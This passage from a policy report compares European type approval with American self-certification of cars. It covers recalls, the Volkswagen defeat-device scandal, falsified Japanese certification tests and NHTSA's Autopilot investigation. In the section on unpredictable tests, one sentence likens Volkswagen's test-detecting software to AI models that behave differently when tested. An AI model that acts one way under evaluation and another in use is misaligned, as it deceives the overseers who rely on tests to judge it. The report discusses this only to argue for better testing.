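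Climate explains some of the delay. Inflators degrade faster in Florida than in most of Europe, so American drivers began dying earlier and the authorities there had more evidence to act on. But by 2024 the American deaths had been public knowledge for well over a decade, and European regulators did not need to wait for deaths in Europe. The death in Reims also shows that it is dangerous to treat cooler regions as safe. One company's cars are too little evidence to tell which regime generally reacts faster, but European approval before sale did not guarantee a faster response afterwards.

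Registration law may matter more than the choice between pre-market approval and self-certification. German authorities can withdraw a car's registration if the owner ignores a recall, a power NHTSA lacks. A country could combine that power with self-certification just as easily.

### Do recalls reduce accidents?

Few studies have measured whether recalls make driving safer. The best known is *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?* (2011), by the economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva. They had accident records for individual drivers, but for different drivers each year, so they could not follow individuals over time. Instead, they grouped drivers by vehicle model, followed each group from year to year, and compared its accidents with the model's recalls, a method known as a synthetic panel.

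Benitez-Silva and Bae estimated that a 10% increase in a model's recall rate reduces its accidents by between 0.78% and 1.6%. An earlier version of their paper, *Do Vehicle Recalls Reduce the Number of Accidents?* (2005), put the effect at around 2%. The effect was larger for recalls classed as hazardous, and especially strong for injury accidents involving the vehicles more likely to be at fault. Models whose owners had more of the repairs done also had fewer accidents in later years. We would expect these results if the repairs were preventing crashes.

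The size of the effect is harder to believe. If it held for larger changes, doubling a model's recall rate would prevent roughly 5% to 11% of its accidents. That is a lot if equipment failure causes only a small share of crashes, as Congress believed in 1966. Manufacturers also do not issue recalls at random, so a recalled model may differ from others in its age, its price or the people who drive it. Grouping drivers by model cannot fully separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the repair.

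Recalls may also prevent harm before any repair by making drivers more careful. *The effects of automobile recalls on the severity of accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found that after a recall of a new model, crash injuries became steadily less severe over the following year, which did not happen with cars that were not under recall. The economists attributed this partly to repairs and partly to drivers taking more care until their cars were fixed. However, careful driving gives little protection against an air bag that explodes in a crash caused by somebody else.

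Insurance claims give a more direct measure for one kind of defect. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which insurers fund, studied vehicles recalled for fire risks. Before the recall, their owners made 23% more claims for non-crash fires than owners of other vehicles, and afterwards 12% more, according to Insurance Journal's *How seriously should a vehicle owner take a recall notice?* (2014). The recalls removed about half of the extra risk. The institute suggested that some of the remainder came from owners who had ignored the notice, which fits the completion rates of the period. But such fires are rare, at 2.6 claims a year per 10,000 insured vehicles, so the improvement is roughly 30 fewer claims a year per million vehicles. Other changes between the two periods, such as the ageing of the cars, could also have affected the comparison.

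Together, these studies suggest that recalls probably prevent accidents and injuries, but they are not enough to reliably estimate how many lives recalls save. The insurance study has the more believable effect size, but it covers only fires.

### Does the cost of recalls deter defects?

Recalls could also prevent harm that completion rates don't measure. A manufacturer that expects to pay for repairs has a reason to design and test its next car more carefully, which benefits every buyer of that car. According to a 2009 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, carmakers were spending well over $12 billion a year in the United States on correcting vehicles, or 1% to 3% of revenue. That total includes warranty work and other repairs unrelated to safety, so safety recalls cost less. Takata's recalls forced it to seek bankruptcy protection and sell most of its assets.

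However, Takata's collapse is weak evidence of deterrence. The prospect of ruin did not stop the company from selling the inflators or falsifying its data, probably because the losses were uncertain and many years away. Bankruptcy also limits a company's losses to what it owns, so once the likely damage exceeds that amount, further damage costs its shareholders nothing.

Low completion rates weaken the incentive further, because a manufacturer pays for a repair only when an owner brings in the car. At a completion rate of 62%, it avoids more than a third of the repair bill, although owners who ignore the recall may still sue if they are hurt.

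The number of recalls cannot show whether deterrence works. American manufacturers and NHTSA issued 562 vehicle recalls in 2005 and 891 in 2025, but the increase could mean that cars have more defects or have become more complicated, or that companies admit faults sooner. A better test would compare the number of defects in cars from manufacturers that face different recall costs, but most manufacturers sell under the same rules.

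NHTSA's records suggest that manufacturers are slower to volunteer the most expensive recalls. From 2005 to 2025, the recalls that NHTSA classes as "influenced", meaning that the agency helped bring them about, made up 13% of all vehicle recalls but 39% of the vehicles recalled. This may be because the agency concentrates on defects that affect many cars, but a costly recall also gives a company more reason to delay admitting the defect, as GM did with its ignition switch. Heavy recall costs probably make manufacturers more careful before sale but also less willing to disclose defects afterwards, so the penalties for late reporting matter as much as the cost of the repairs.

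## How does European type approval work, and has it made cars safer?

How well type approval protects drivers depends on how closely authorities examine each design and what they do after the cars leave the factory.

### From application to certificate

Regulation (EU) 2018/858 (European Union, 2024, consolidated text) gives manufacturers several routes to approval. A manufacturer can submit the whole car in a single operation, or first collect separate certificates for systems and components, such as the brakes and headlamps, and then apply for the complete car. A supplier can therefore get a headlamp approved once and sell it for many models. Every route has the same requirements, which number more than 70 according to the European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024).

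In the application, the manufacturer must declare that it has not applied for the same type elsewhere, that no authority has refused or withdrawn approval for it, and that it has not cancelled an earlier application. Without the rule on cancelled applications, a manufacturer could cancel when the tests were going badly and apply again in another country. The authority and the technical service may demand access to the car's software and algorithms and ask how the engineers developed them.

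For a typical approval, the manufacturer supplies about a dozen pre-production cars, according to EUbusiness, a news site that covers EU policy. Where a test procedure allows a range of settings, the technical service may pick any value within the range, which makes it harder to design a car that passes only at one known setting. Computer simulation can replace some physical tests if the authority agrees.

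If the authority approves the car, it sends the certificate and test reports to the authorities of the other member states, which must not bar a compliant car from their markets. They do not repeat the examination, so one authority's mistake can let a dangerous car into all 27 countries. The other authorities can still act against a car that turns out to be dangerous or non-compliant.

CSES's *Fitness Check of the Legal Framework for the Type-Approval of Motor Vehicles* (2013), a consultants' evaluation for the Commission, put the administrative cost of approving one model at €0.7 million to €1 million, including staff, tests and fees. This is a small expense for a large carmaker. Small makers of trailers and specialised trucks paid about €50,000 to €150,000, often a larger share of their turnover.

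The member states together had the equivalent of 700 to 1,000 full-time employees working on type approval, more than 85% of them in Germany, Italy, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. That is a small workforce for a system that covers cars, vans, trucks, buses and trailers, and it was probably enough only because technical services ran the tests.

### Checks on production

Approving a design protects drivers only if the factory keeps building the car the authority examined. The authority must test samples from the factory at the intervals the technical rules set, or at least every three years if they set none. It also checks a sample of the certificates of conformity. Since July 2026, the regulation has required manufacturers to supply these certificates electronically and member states to let the public look them up by vehicle identification number.

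Manufacturers often change a design during production, and they must report any change to the details in the approval file. If the authority decides that the car still complies and no test needs repeating, it updates the file. A change that needs new tests requires an extension of the approval, and one too large for an extension requires a new approval. Seven years after the last update to a car's file, the authority must check that the design still meets all the relevant rules, but it does not have to repeat the tests.

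### Who pays the examiner?

The manufacturer pays fees to the authority and usually hires the technical service that runs the tests. A laboratory with a reputation for failing cars could lose customers to a more lenient one. The Commission wanted to stop manufacturers from paying laboratories directly, but the EU institutions dropped the idea when they agreed on the new regulation, according to EUbusiness' *Dieselgate* (2017). The regulation also lets a manufacturer's in-house technical service carry out certain tests.

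Manufacturers can choose which authority approves their cars, which adds to the pressure. Each approval brings fees and work for local laboratories, and an authority that refuses a car may also lose the manufacturer's next model.

CSES found that member states interpreted the rules differently, especially those on production checks, and that this encouraged "type approval hopping". Some of the people it consulted suggested that certain authorities did essentially no production testing. CSES saw no sign that hopping was widespread, but it relied heavily on interviews and surveys of officials and companies. Lenient authorities and their customers have little reason to report the leniency.

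Until the reform, only the country that had approved a car could order its recall, as EUbusiness explains. To do so, its officials might have to admit their own mistake and perhaps impose heavy costs on a manufacturer that employed thousands of people in their country. Recalls could be particularly slow when another country had approved the car, and a car recalled in one member state might stay on the road unrepaired in another.

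### What the 2018 regulation changed

The Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015 made fixing these weaknesses politically urgent, and the new regulation has applied since September 2020. Before then, European governments had done very little checking of cars already on sale. Officials from the German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities testified to a European Parliament inquiry into the scandal. According to *See, hear, speak no evil*, a summary of the hearings by the campaign group Transport & Environment, none of those authorities had checked how cars performed outside the narrow approval test.

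The European Commission also consulted interested parties and received 40 relevant responses. About 74% of respondents thought the approval system was already of fairly high quality, but 47% called the existing market surveillance rules ineffective, and only 2.9% called them effective.

The regulation therefore concentrated on what happens after approval. It introduced a minimum of one market test for every 40,000 new registrations, with at least five tests a year in every country. In countries that do more than five, the number of emissions tests must equal at least a fifth of the minimum number. The EU registers roughly 12 million new vehicles a year, so the rule requires only about 300 tests across the union.

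The Commission must also test vehicles at its own expense. It chooses which cars the manufacturer must supply, and it cannot use the laboratory that ran the original approval tests. If a car fails, the Commission can start an EU-wide recall and impose fines of up to €30,000 per car, EUbusiness reports. National authorities can demand recalls of cars that another country approved.

Authorities that grant approvals now face audits too. The Commission must normally assess each one every five years, including a random sample of its approvals, and publish a summary. But a visit should normally last no more than two days, which is little time to judge an authority that may have handled hundreds of complicated files. The recitals to the European Union regulation also describe the resulting recommendations as non-binding.

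Independent groups with suitable laboratories can obtain the data they need to repeat the approval tests. Their results may prompt an investigation, but only tests by or for the authorities count as proof that a car does not comply. The European Court of Auditors warned in 2019 that high costs might limit such testing, according to *EU vehicle emissions laws improved since Dieselgate, but challenges remain*.

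These reforms moved European regulation closer to the American practice of looking for faults in cars already on sale.

### Do member states carry out the checks?

The most detailed evidence comes from the European Court of Auditors, which examined how authorities verified the carbon dioxide figures on certificates of conformity between 2020 and 2022. An official must attend at least one production test per manufacturer every three years. Authorities in two of the three countries the auditors visited had not carried out the required checks. According to the European Business Review, German officials attended 79 tests in 2020 and 2021, Italian officials two and Dutch officials none.

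The pandemic may explain some of the missed visits, but German officials worked through it too. The Dutch result is worrying because the Netherlands is one of the countries that handle the most approvals, and its certificates are valid throughout the EU. The audit covered carbon dioxide rather than crash safety, so it does not show that unsafe cars got through, but the same authorities are responsible for production checks on both.

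The auditors also found that the Commission had little information about whether countries were doing these checks. The regulation required every member state to report on its approval and market surveillance work by September 2025, a year before the Commission's evaluation of the regulation was due. Teffer (2026), a journalist at the investigative outlet Follow the Money, requested the reports in May 2026 and found that only three countries had sent one. Countries that sent no report may still have tested many cars, but the Commission cannot easily tell.

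More reassuringly, the Commission's own Joint Research Centre found no violations in the standard laboratory and road emissions tests it ran in 2023. This suggests that the cars it tested met the rules under standard conditions, although those are the conditions manufacturers prepare for.

### Are EU-approved cars safer?

CSES concluded that the European rules had probably improved safety by making certain technologies compulsory. Road deaths had fallen across Europe, but the consultants could not determine how much the rules had contributed because so many other things had changed. Their conclusion also concerns what the rules required, so it provides little evidence about whether requiring an authority to approve cars before sale made them safer.

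The most direct comparison of European and American cars is a 2015 study by researchers at the University of Michigan and SAFER, a Swedish centre for vehicle and traffic safety. The American carmakers' trade association funded it while the EU and the United States were negotiating a trade agreement. The researchers tested whether cars that met European standards protected their occupants about as well as cars that met American standards.

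Americans and Europeans have different kinds of crashes, so the researchers could not simply compare injury rates. They collected crash records from both regions, with medical information about injuries and estimates of how abruptly the cars had changed speed, and converted the records to common definitions. They used the American records to build a statistical model of the risk of serious or fatal injury in US-regulated cars, and the European records to build one for EU-regulated cars. They then applied both models to one set of American crashes and one set of European crashes.

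| Type of crash | Set of crashes | Predicted risk in US-regulated cars | Predicted risk in EU-regulated cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front and side | American | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Front and side | European | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Rollover | American | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| Rollover | European | 6.7% | 10.3% |

In front and side crashes, the predicted risk was lower in EU cars, by about a third for the American set of crashes and a fifth for the European set. In rollovers, the risk was lower in US cars, by roughly 45% and 35% respectively. The estimates were uncertain, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 5.7 percentage points, so the researchers concluded only that each market's cars were "most likely" safer in the crashes where they did better.

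The models estimate the risk to people inside a car once it has crashed, not how well the car avoids crashes or how badly it injures a pedestrian. The European and American databases also selected crashes in different ways, and the researchers could only partly correct for the difference. The cars are now old, and the study came out before either market required automatic emergency braking.

Type approval is a poor explanation for this mixed result. If an authority's examination made cars safer in general, EU cars should have done better in rollovers too. Differences in the standards are a more likely cause. For instance, the United States sets a minimum roof strength for cars, and the EU has no equivalent rule. Consumer organisations and governments also publish star ratings from crash tests that are often more demanding than the law, and many manufacturers design cars to do well in these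 tests.

### What national death rates can and cannot show

In 2024 about 45 people per million died on the EU's roads, compared with about 115 per million in the United States. Americans drive much further, which accounts for part of the gap. They also drive larger vehicles, often on wide, fast roads through towns, and the two regions differ in their vehicle standards and in how they enforce rules on speed, alcohol and seat belts.

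Road death rates differ widely between countries that use the same system. Romania's rate is nearly four times Sweden's, although both countries accept the same type approvals. Canada uses self-certification and has standards close to the American ones, but about 50 people per million die on its roads each year, which is much closer to the European rate than to the American one. A country can therefore use self-certification and still have fairly safe roads, although this does not prove that self-certification is harmless.

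### The argument over self-certification

CSES found no support in Europe for switching to the American system. Those it consulted thought self-certification would create much more uncertainty, require many more checks on cars already on sale, and expose companies to more lawsuits, which would raise their insurance costs. These arguments are mostly about cost and predictability rather than safety. CSES interviewed 77 people and ran three surveys, and many participants were officials, laboratories and manufacturers that had already invested in type approval.

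American carmakers reply that their own system is stricter in practice. A European manufacturer supplies the cars for its approval tests, whereas NHTSA buys the cars it tests from dealers. An American manufacturer is responsible for ensuring that every car it sells complies, and it has no official certificate to use as a defense. If it certifies a car that does not comply, it may face a recall, fines and lawsuits.

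The litigation risk that worried Europeans is one reason to take this reply seriously. However, the threat of punishment works only if someone finds the fault, and NHTSA tests only some models and usually finishes its investigations late. The contrast has also weakened since 2020, because European authorities must now test cars from the market.

### The dispute over mutual recognition

The EU belongs to a 1958 United Nations agreement whose members accept one another's approvals under UN Regulations. The United States never joined because it does not issue such approvals for safety. It belongs instead to a 1998 agreement under which countries develop common technical rules without having to accept one another's certificates. Manufacturers that sell in both markets must therefore follow two sets of rules, some of which are incompatible, including those on lighting and certain crash requirements,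 according to ETSC.

In August 2025 the EU and the United States announced, as part of a trade deal, that they intended to recognise each other's car standards. This could spare manufacturers the cost of redesigning and retesting cars to sell them in both markets. Cities including Paris, Brussels and Amsterdam, together with more than 75 civil society organisations, urged the EU to reconsider. They argued that accepting US standards would let in more dangerous vehicles, and pointed out that road deaths had fallen in Europe since 2010 while rising in the United States.

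Their case is strongest on protecting people outside the car, who have no say in the purchase and can't weigh the car's risks against its price as a buyer can. ETSC notes that the EU began phasing in rules to protect pedestrians' legs and heads in 2005, while NHTSA only proposed a similar standard in 2024. EU requirements for emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, and for systems that warn distracted drivers, were due to cover all new cars from July 2026. The American braking standard is stricter but still years away.

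The Michigan and SAFER study gives little support to the claim that the two sets of standards are equivalent, but it contradicts the idea that European cars protect their occupants better in every kind of crash. Mutual recognition could let manufacturers choose the weaker standard for each market, unless the governments agreed to keep the stronger rule wherever the two differed.

Some mass-produced vehicles already enter Europe without meeting all its safety rules. They come in through individual vehicle approval, in which an authority approves a single vehicle rather than a design. In a letter published by Transport & Environment (2024), the Commission acknowledged that companies were using this route to sell "significant volumes" of such vehicles. Large American pick-up trucks are the best-known example. The Commission said it was determined to improve the situation, but companies would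 no longer need the loophole if Europe fully recognised American standards.

The joint statement did not change European law, which still forbids member states to register vehicles that do not comply with the type-approval regulation. It referred to standards but did not specify who would check that cars met them. The EU could accept American standards but still require a European authority to test each design before sale. If it accepted American self-certification as well, cars could go on sale in Europe without any authority examining them first, and Europeans would depend on market surveillance and recalls to find the dangerous ones.

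## What did the emissions scandals show about testing before sale?

The Volkswagen diesel scandal is evidence of how little an approval test can reveal when the manufacturer knows exactly what the test will be. European and American authorities both approved the cars before sale, and their tests missed the same trick. Manufacturers in the United States certify the safety of their own cars, but emissions require a certificate from the EPA, which Volkswagen's diesels had for model years 2009 to 2015. So although the United States caught the company cheating, the scandal is poor evidence for or against self-certification.

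### How a car can recognise a test

To measure a car's exhaust for approval, a laboratory puts the driven wheels on rollers and connects instruments to the tailpipe. A driver then follows a published schedule that sets the speed for every second. The main American schedule takes about half an hour of driving, and the one Europe used until 2017 took about 20 minutes. Regulators fix the schedule so that every car is driven the same way and another laboratory can repeat the result.

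Software can easily recognise a test that follows a fixed schedule. An engine's computer receives the car's speed and the air temperature, and often the position of the steering wheel. In the laboratory, the car speeds up and slows down for half an hour while nobody steers, and the distance it covers matches the published schedule minute by minute. The EPA alleged that Volkswagen's software checked the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and ran the emission controls at full strength when the readings matched a test. Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

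Volkswagen gained from this because cleaning diesel exhaust costs money. The main difficulty is removing nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and can worsen asthma. Some of the cars stored NOx in a trap that needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clear it. Others injected a urea solution, which the owner has to refill. Running either system less on the road saves fuel or urea and can make parts last longer.

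American law calls such software a defeat device, a design feature that makes emission controls work less well in ordinary driving than in the official test. The EPA may not certify a car that has one, but its standard tests could not detect this software because the car ran clean during them. The agency also checked some cars after sale, but largely on the same laboratory schedules, so those checks had the same weakness.

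### The road tests that exposed Volkswagen

The first good evidence came from a small research project commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure how much European diesel cars sold in the United States emitted on the road. The university's award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

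The engineers tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Before choosing the cars, they checked them for engine and exhaust faults and found none. They put portable instruments in each car and drove it over five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. West Virginia University's news service confirmed that the two worst cars were Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

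High emissions on the road do not prove cheating, since hills and hard acceleration make any engine work harder. But the California Air Resources Board (CARB) had also tested both Volkswagens on rollers in its laboratory, where the Jetta emitted about half the limit and the Passat just over a third. The laboratory test included a cold start, when exhaust systems usually work worst, while the engineers had warmed the cars up before the road tests. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse Volkswagen of anything, and warned against drawing conclusions about other diesels from three cars.

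CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and in December 2014 started a recall to update the software. CARB tested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road, changed its laboratory tests to look for the cause, and found that road emissions were still too high. The agencies then made clear they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the results.

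Volkswagen admitted to the defeat devices in September 2015. On 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars, which the agency said emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit in normal driving, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Pre-market approval had not kept the cars off the road, but Volkswagen needed a new certificate every model year, which helped force it to confess.

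### Penalties and repairs in the United States and Europe

Volkswagen had installed the software in 11 million cars worldwide. The EPA's first notice covered about 4% of them, yet most of the more than €32 billion the company has paid in fines and compensation went to the United States, according to *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a report in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

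In June 2016, nine months after the notice, Volkswagen agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion with the US government, California and car owners. Owners could sell their cars back at their value before the scandal, or keep them and wait for a repair that regulators approved. Volkswagen had to buy back or repair 85% of the cars by mid-2019 or pay more. Ordinary safety recalls, which don't offer owners thousands of dollars to respond, reach only about two-thirds of vehicles. In January 2017 the company also agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges and pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

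Germany's approval authority, the KBA, ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars in October 2015, soon after the Americans had exposed the software. Volkswagen planned repairs to about 8.5 million cars across the EU. Most needed only a software update, and Volkswagen made no general offer to buy them back. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

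The contrast comes partly from the standards. The American NOx limit was about a quarter of the limit for most of the European cars, so a software update didn't have to reduce emissions as far in Europe. American law also made it easier for owners to sue as a group.

The authorities also differed in power and motive. The EPA could block Volkswagen's next models and seek a penalty for every car already sold. In Europe, the country that had approved a car still decided whether to recall it. For many of these cars that was Germany, where Volkswagen was the largest manufacturer. Diesels made up about half of new cars in the EU in 2015, but only a small share in the United States. American officials could punish a foreign company without threatening many local jobs.

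The KBA later acted on other manufacturers' diesels, with measures that included mandatory recalls and both mandatory and voluntary software updates, according to Blackstone Chambers, a group of London barristers.

### The wider gap between laboratory and road

Europe already had good reason to distrust its laboratory test. ICCT's *Real-world exhaust emissions from modern diesel cars* (2014), published eleven months before the EPA's notice, covered 15 diesel cars over 97 trips, including the three cars from the West Virginia study. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the European NOx limit on the road. ICCT noted that most of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a European Commission working group that was already drafting a road test. Officials therefore knew that cars were much dirtier outside the laboratory, but no European authority had exposed Volkswagen's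 software.

Most of this wider gap probably did not come from software that recognised a test. A manufacturer could also design the emission controls to work well at the temperatures and speeds used in the laboratory and less well at others. Whether that is illegal depends on how a court interprets the ban on defeat devices.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software could be a defeat device even if it did not detect when a car was being tested. The software in question ran an exhaust control at full strength only between 15°C and 33°C and below 1,000 metres, and the court counted it as a defeat device because Europeans often drive in colder weather.

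Lady Justice Cockerill took a much narrower view in July 2026, when she ruled in the English High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation*, a case that began with claims by about 1.6 million people. She held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the controls work better during it, so weaker controls on the road were not enough. Both sides also agreed that the cars had never had to meet the approval limits outside the approval test.

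The trial covered 20 sample vehicles and about 40 alleged types of defeat device. The judge dismissed every allegation against Ford, Nissan and Renault, according to One Essex Court, another barristers' chambers. She found one prohibited device in some Mercedes cars and another in some older Peugeots and Citroëns. Mercedes had removed its device with an update in December 2015, and Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reported that the judge did not think it had made the emission controls less effective.

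The definition affected the result. The High Court concluded that most of the allegations would have failed even on a broader reading, but that it would then have found defeat devices in cars from every lead manufacturer. The claimants' lawyers objected that the judge had declined to follow several rulings of the EU court, as British judges have been allowed to do since Brexit. They planned to ask the Court of Appeal for permission to challenge the decision, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026). The High Court scheduled a trial on remedies for October 2026, eleven years after the scandal broke.

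A regulator can avoid much of this argument by setting a limit that applies on the road. Since September 2017, new types of car in the EU have had to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as a laboratory test. The road test lasts 90 to 120 minutes and mixes town, country and motorway driving. Traffic, weather and hills vary, so there is no fixed schedule for the car's software to detect. The first version let diesels emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit. The EU reduced that multiple to about 1.5 for new types in 2020.

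The road test appears to have worked, though not perfectly. The TRUE Initiative, which measures exhaust from the roadside as cars drive past, has found much lower NOx emissions from diesels approved under the new rules than from those approved just before them. The Joint Research Centre's clean results from 2023 also suggest that the test worked. But the rules leave out very cold weather and extreme driving, so manufacturers can still concentrate on the conditions the rules cover.

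For carbon dioxide, by comparison, the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test but no limit on the road. ICCT put the gap between official and real-world figures at 38% in 2013. In 2024 the European Commission estimated it at about 20%, using data from fuel meters inside cars first registered in 2021. The two methods differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but a large gap remained after the better laboratory test was introduced.

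### When the manufacturer falsifies the test

Volkswagen built cars that behaved differently during testing, and several Japanese manufacturers tampered with the tests. Under Japan's type approval system, a public institute examines each application, but manufacturers supply some of the test data.

The largest case began when a whistleblower at Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, led the company to discover a rigged side-crash test (Insurance Journal, 2023). An outside investigation then found 174 more irregularities in 25 categories of test, affecting 64 models and three engines (Toyota, *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications*, 2023). Some dated from the late 1980s (DW, *Is Japan's car-testing scandal the new Dieselgate?*), so the approval system had missed them for more than 30 years.

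In one side-crash test, Daihatsu submitted data from the passenger's side as if it came from the driver's side. For three light trucks, employees rigged the air bags to inflate on a timer. Such a test can show how well an air bag protects a dummy, but not whether the truck's sensors would have detected the crash in time. The transport ministry (MLIT) revoked the approvals of all three trucks in January 2024, according to Jiji Press' *ダイハツの型式指定取り消し 認証不正、トラック3車種* (2024).

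Government inspectors found cases that the companies had missed or left out. Daihatsu reported 142 instances of falsification in models for the Japanese market, and inspectors found 14 more, according to MLIT's *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に関する国土交通省の対応について* (2024). The ministry ordered 85 other companies to check their own records, and five admitted falsification: Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha. Toyota reported seven affected models and told the ministry in July 2024 that it had found no others, but inspectors then identified seven more.

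The companies insisted that their cars were safe. According to Just Auto, an industry news site, Toyota pointed out that in one crash test it had used an 1,800 kg cart, which was heavier than the rules required. A heavier cart normally makes the test harder to pass, so this breach probably did not hide a weak car. But Toyota had also set off air bags with a timer, which this defence does not cover.

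The ministry's retests of the affected models give unusually good evidence of how much danger the falsification had hidden. The results appear in MLIT's *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に係る基準適合性の確認結果について* (2024) for Daihatsu, *トヨタ自動車（株）の不正事案に関する国土交通省の対応について* (2024) for Toyota, and *自動車メーカー４社の不正行為に関する国土交通省の対応等について* (2024) for the other four companies.

| Manufacturer | Models with falsified tests | Models Japan rechecked | Models that failed |
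|---|---|---|---|
| Daihatsu | 46 | 45 | 3 |
| Toyota | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha | 31 | 31 | 0 |

Foreign authorities had approved the other six Toyota models, so Japan asked them to do the checks. Only the three Daihatsu trucks failed the retest, because they did not meet the standard for fuel leaks in a rear collision. Daihatsu's *Regarding the publication of the verification results of standard conformity* attributed the failure to a battery fixture that could come loose, a fault unrelated to the falsified tests.

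The table slightly understates the danger. The investigation had also found that the doors of two other Daihatsu-built models might lock in a side crash, which could delay rescue. The company recalled both models in January 2024, and the ministry later counted them among those that met the standards. Neither fault had caused a known accident.

Toyota Industries, another company in the Toyota group, falsified emissions tests on some industrial engines that could not meet the limit, whereas Daihatsu's employees often seem to have falsified safety tests to save time on cars that would have passed. Toyota Industries rewrote engine software, replaced parts partway through endurance tests and swapped results. MLIT's *自動車の型式指定に係る不正行為の防止に向けた検討会 とりまとめ* (2024), an expert panel's report on the scandals, reports that three of the five engine types involved broke the standards.

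The panel found no case in which managers ordered the cheating. Employees had to meet fixed launch dates, and their managers often knew too little about certification to help when a test went wrong. Daihatsu's own investigators blamed an "excessively tight and rigid development schedule" and a workplace where nobody would have noticed deception, according to Manila Bulletin's *Toyota subsidiary to halt shipment of all models over rigged safety tests* (2023).

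Japan had tightened its rules after earlier scandals in 2016, 2017 and 2022, mostly by adding inspections and penalties. The panel wanted manufacturers to have better internal controls and the government to pay more attention to cars after approval. Since April 2026, under MLIT's *自動車等の型式指定申請における不正行為に対応する関係法令を整備します* (2025), manufacturers have had to describe their internal controls when they apply for approval, which is a form of process approval. They must also test production cars and report the results. This should catch cars that differ from the approved sample, but it again relies on the manufacturer's data, so the government's own inspections remain important.

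### Tests that manufacturers cannot predict

A regulator can publish the limit a product must meet without publishing every test condition. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). It did not say what those tests would be. A manufacturer that does not know the test conditions has to make its emissions controls work across ordinary driving.

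Surprise inspections also matter when people, rather than software, do the cheating. In the 2017 Japanese scandal, manufacturers had let unqualified employees carry out final checks on new cars. Some factories ordered those employees off the line when government inspectors visited. The ministry responded by making its inspections unannounced. The factories had been able to hide the practice because they knew when inspectors were coming, much as Volkswagen's software could detect when a car was being tested. AI models that behave differently when tested pose a similar problem.

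But unpredictable tests are harder to interpret. A car may emit more on one trip than another because of wind, traffic or the driver, and a manufacturer that fails can fairly ask whether its competitors faced the same conditions. In the English case, both sides had extensive testing data, but the High Court concluded that no method of isolating the effect of one software setting was entirely satisfactory. A sensible regulator would keep a fixed test for comparing products and add varied tests to check that the results hold under other conditions.

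Somebody outside the company also has to test the product that customers use. The West Virginia engineers could do this cheaply because anyone can get a car, attach instruments and drive it without the manufacturer's help. But they could not inspect Volkswagen's software or make the company answer questions. Volkswagen confessed more than a year after their report, and getting that confession took regulators with their own laboratory and the power to keep the next year's cars off the market.

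## How do the two regimes treat car software that changes after sale?

Driver-assistance software is the closest thing in a car to an AI model. Engineers train much of it on recorded driving instead of writing every rule by hand, manufacturers update it over the internet, and drivers use it in conditions that no test covered. Tesla has released such software under both regimes. Its Autopilot, designed mainly for motorways, combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles junctions and city streets. Despite the names, drivers must watch the road with either system and remain responsible for the car.

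### The Autopilot investigation

American safety standards don't cover how well a driver-assistance system steers or how closely it monitors the driver, so Tesla had nothing to certify about Autopilot's performance before releasing it. NHTSA could intervene only by finding a defect afterwards. In August 2021 it opened a preliminary evaluation of 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). The evaluation took almost ten months instead of the intended 120 days, and the engineering analysis ran for another 18 months before Tesla agreed to a recall.

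Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. They set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the evidence was unclear (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). The largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people.

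For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of those crashes, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. In the 135 incidents where investigators could tell how the driver had reacted, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot handled much of the driving without doing enough to keep drivers attentive, and that Tesla was an "industry outlier" in this respect. Drivers had crashed while passing Tesla's attention checks. Professional test drivers watch the road, so their tests would probably have missed this defect.

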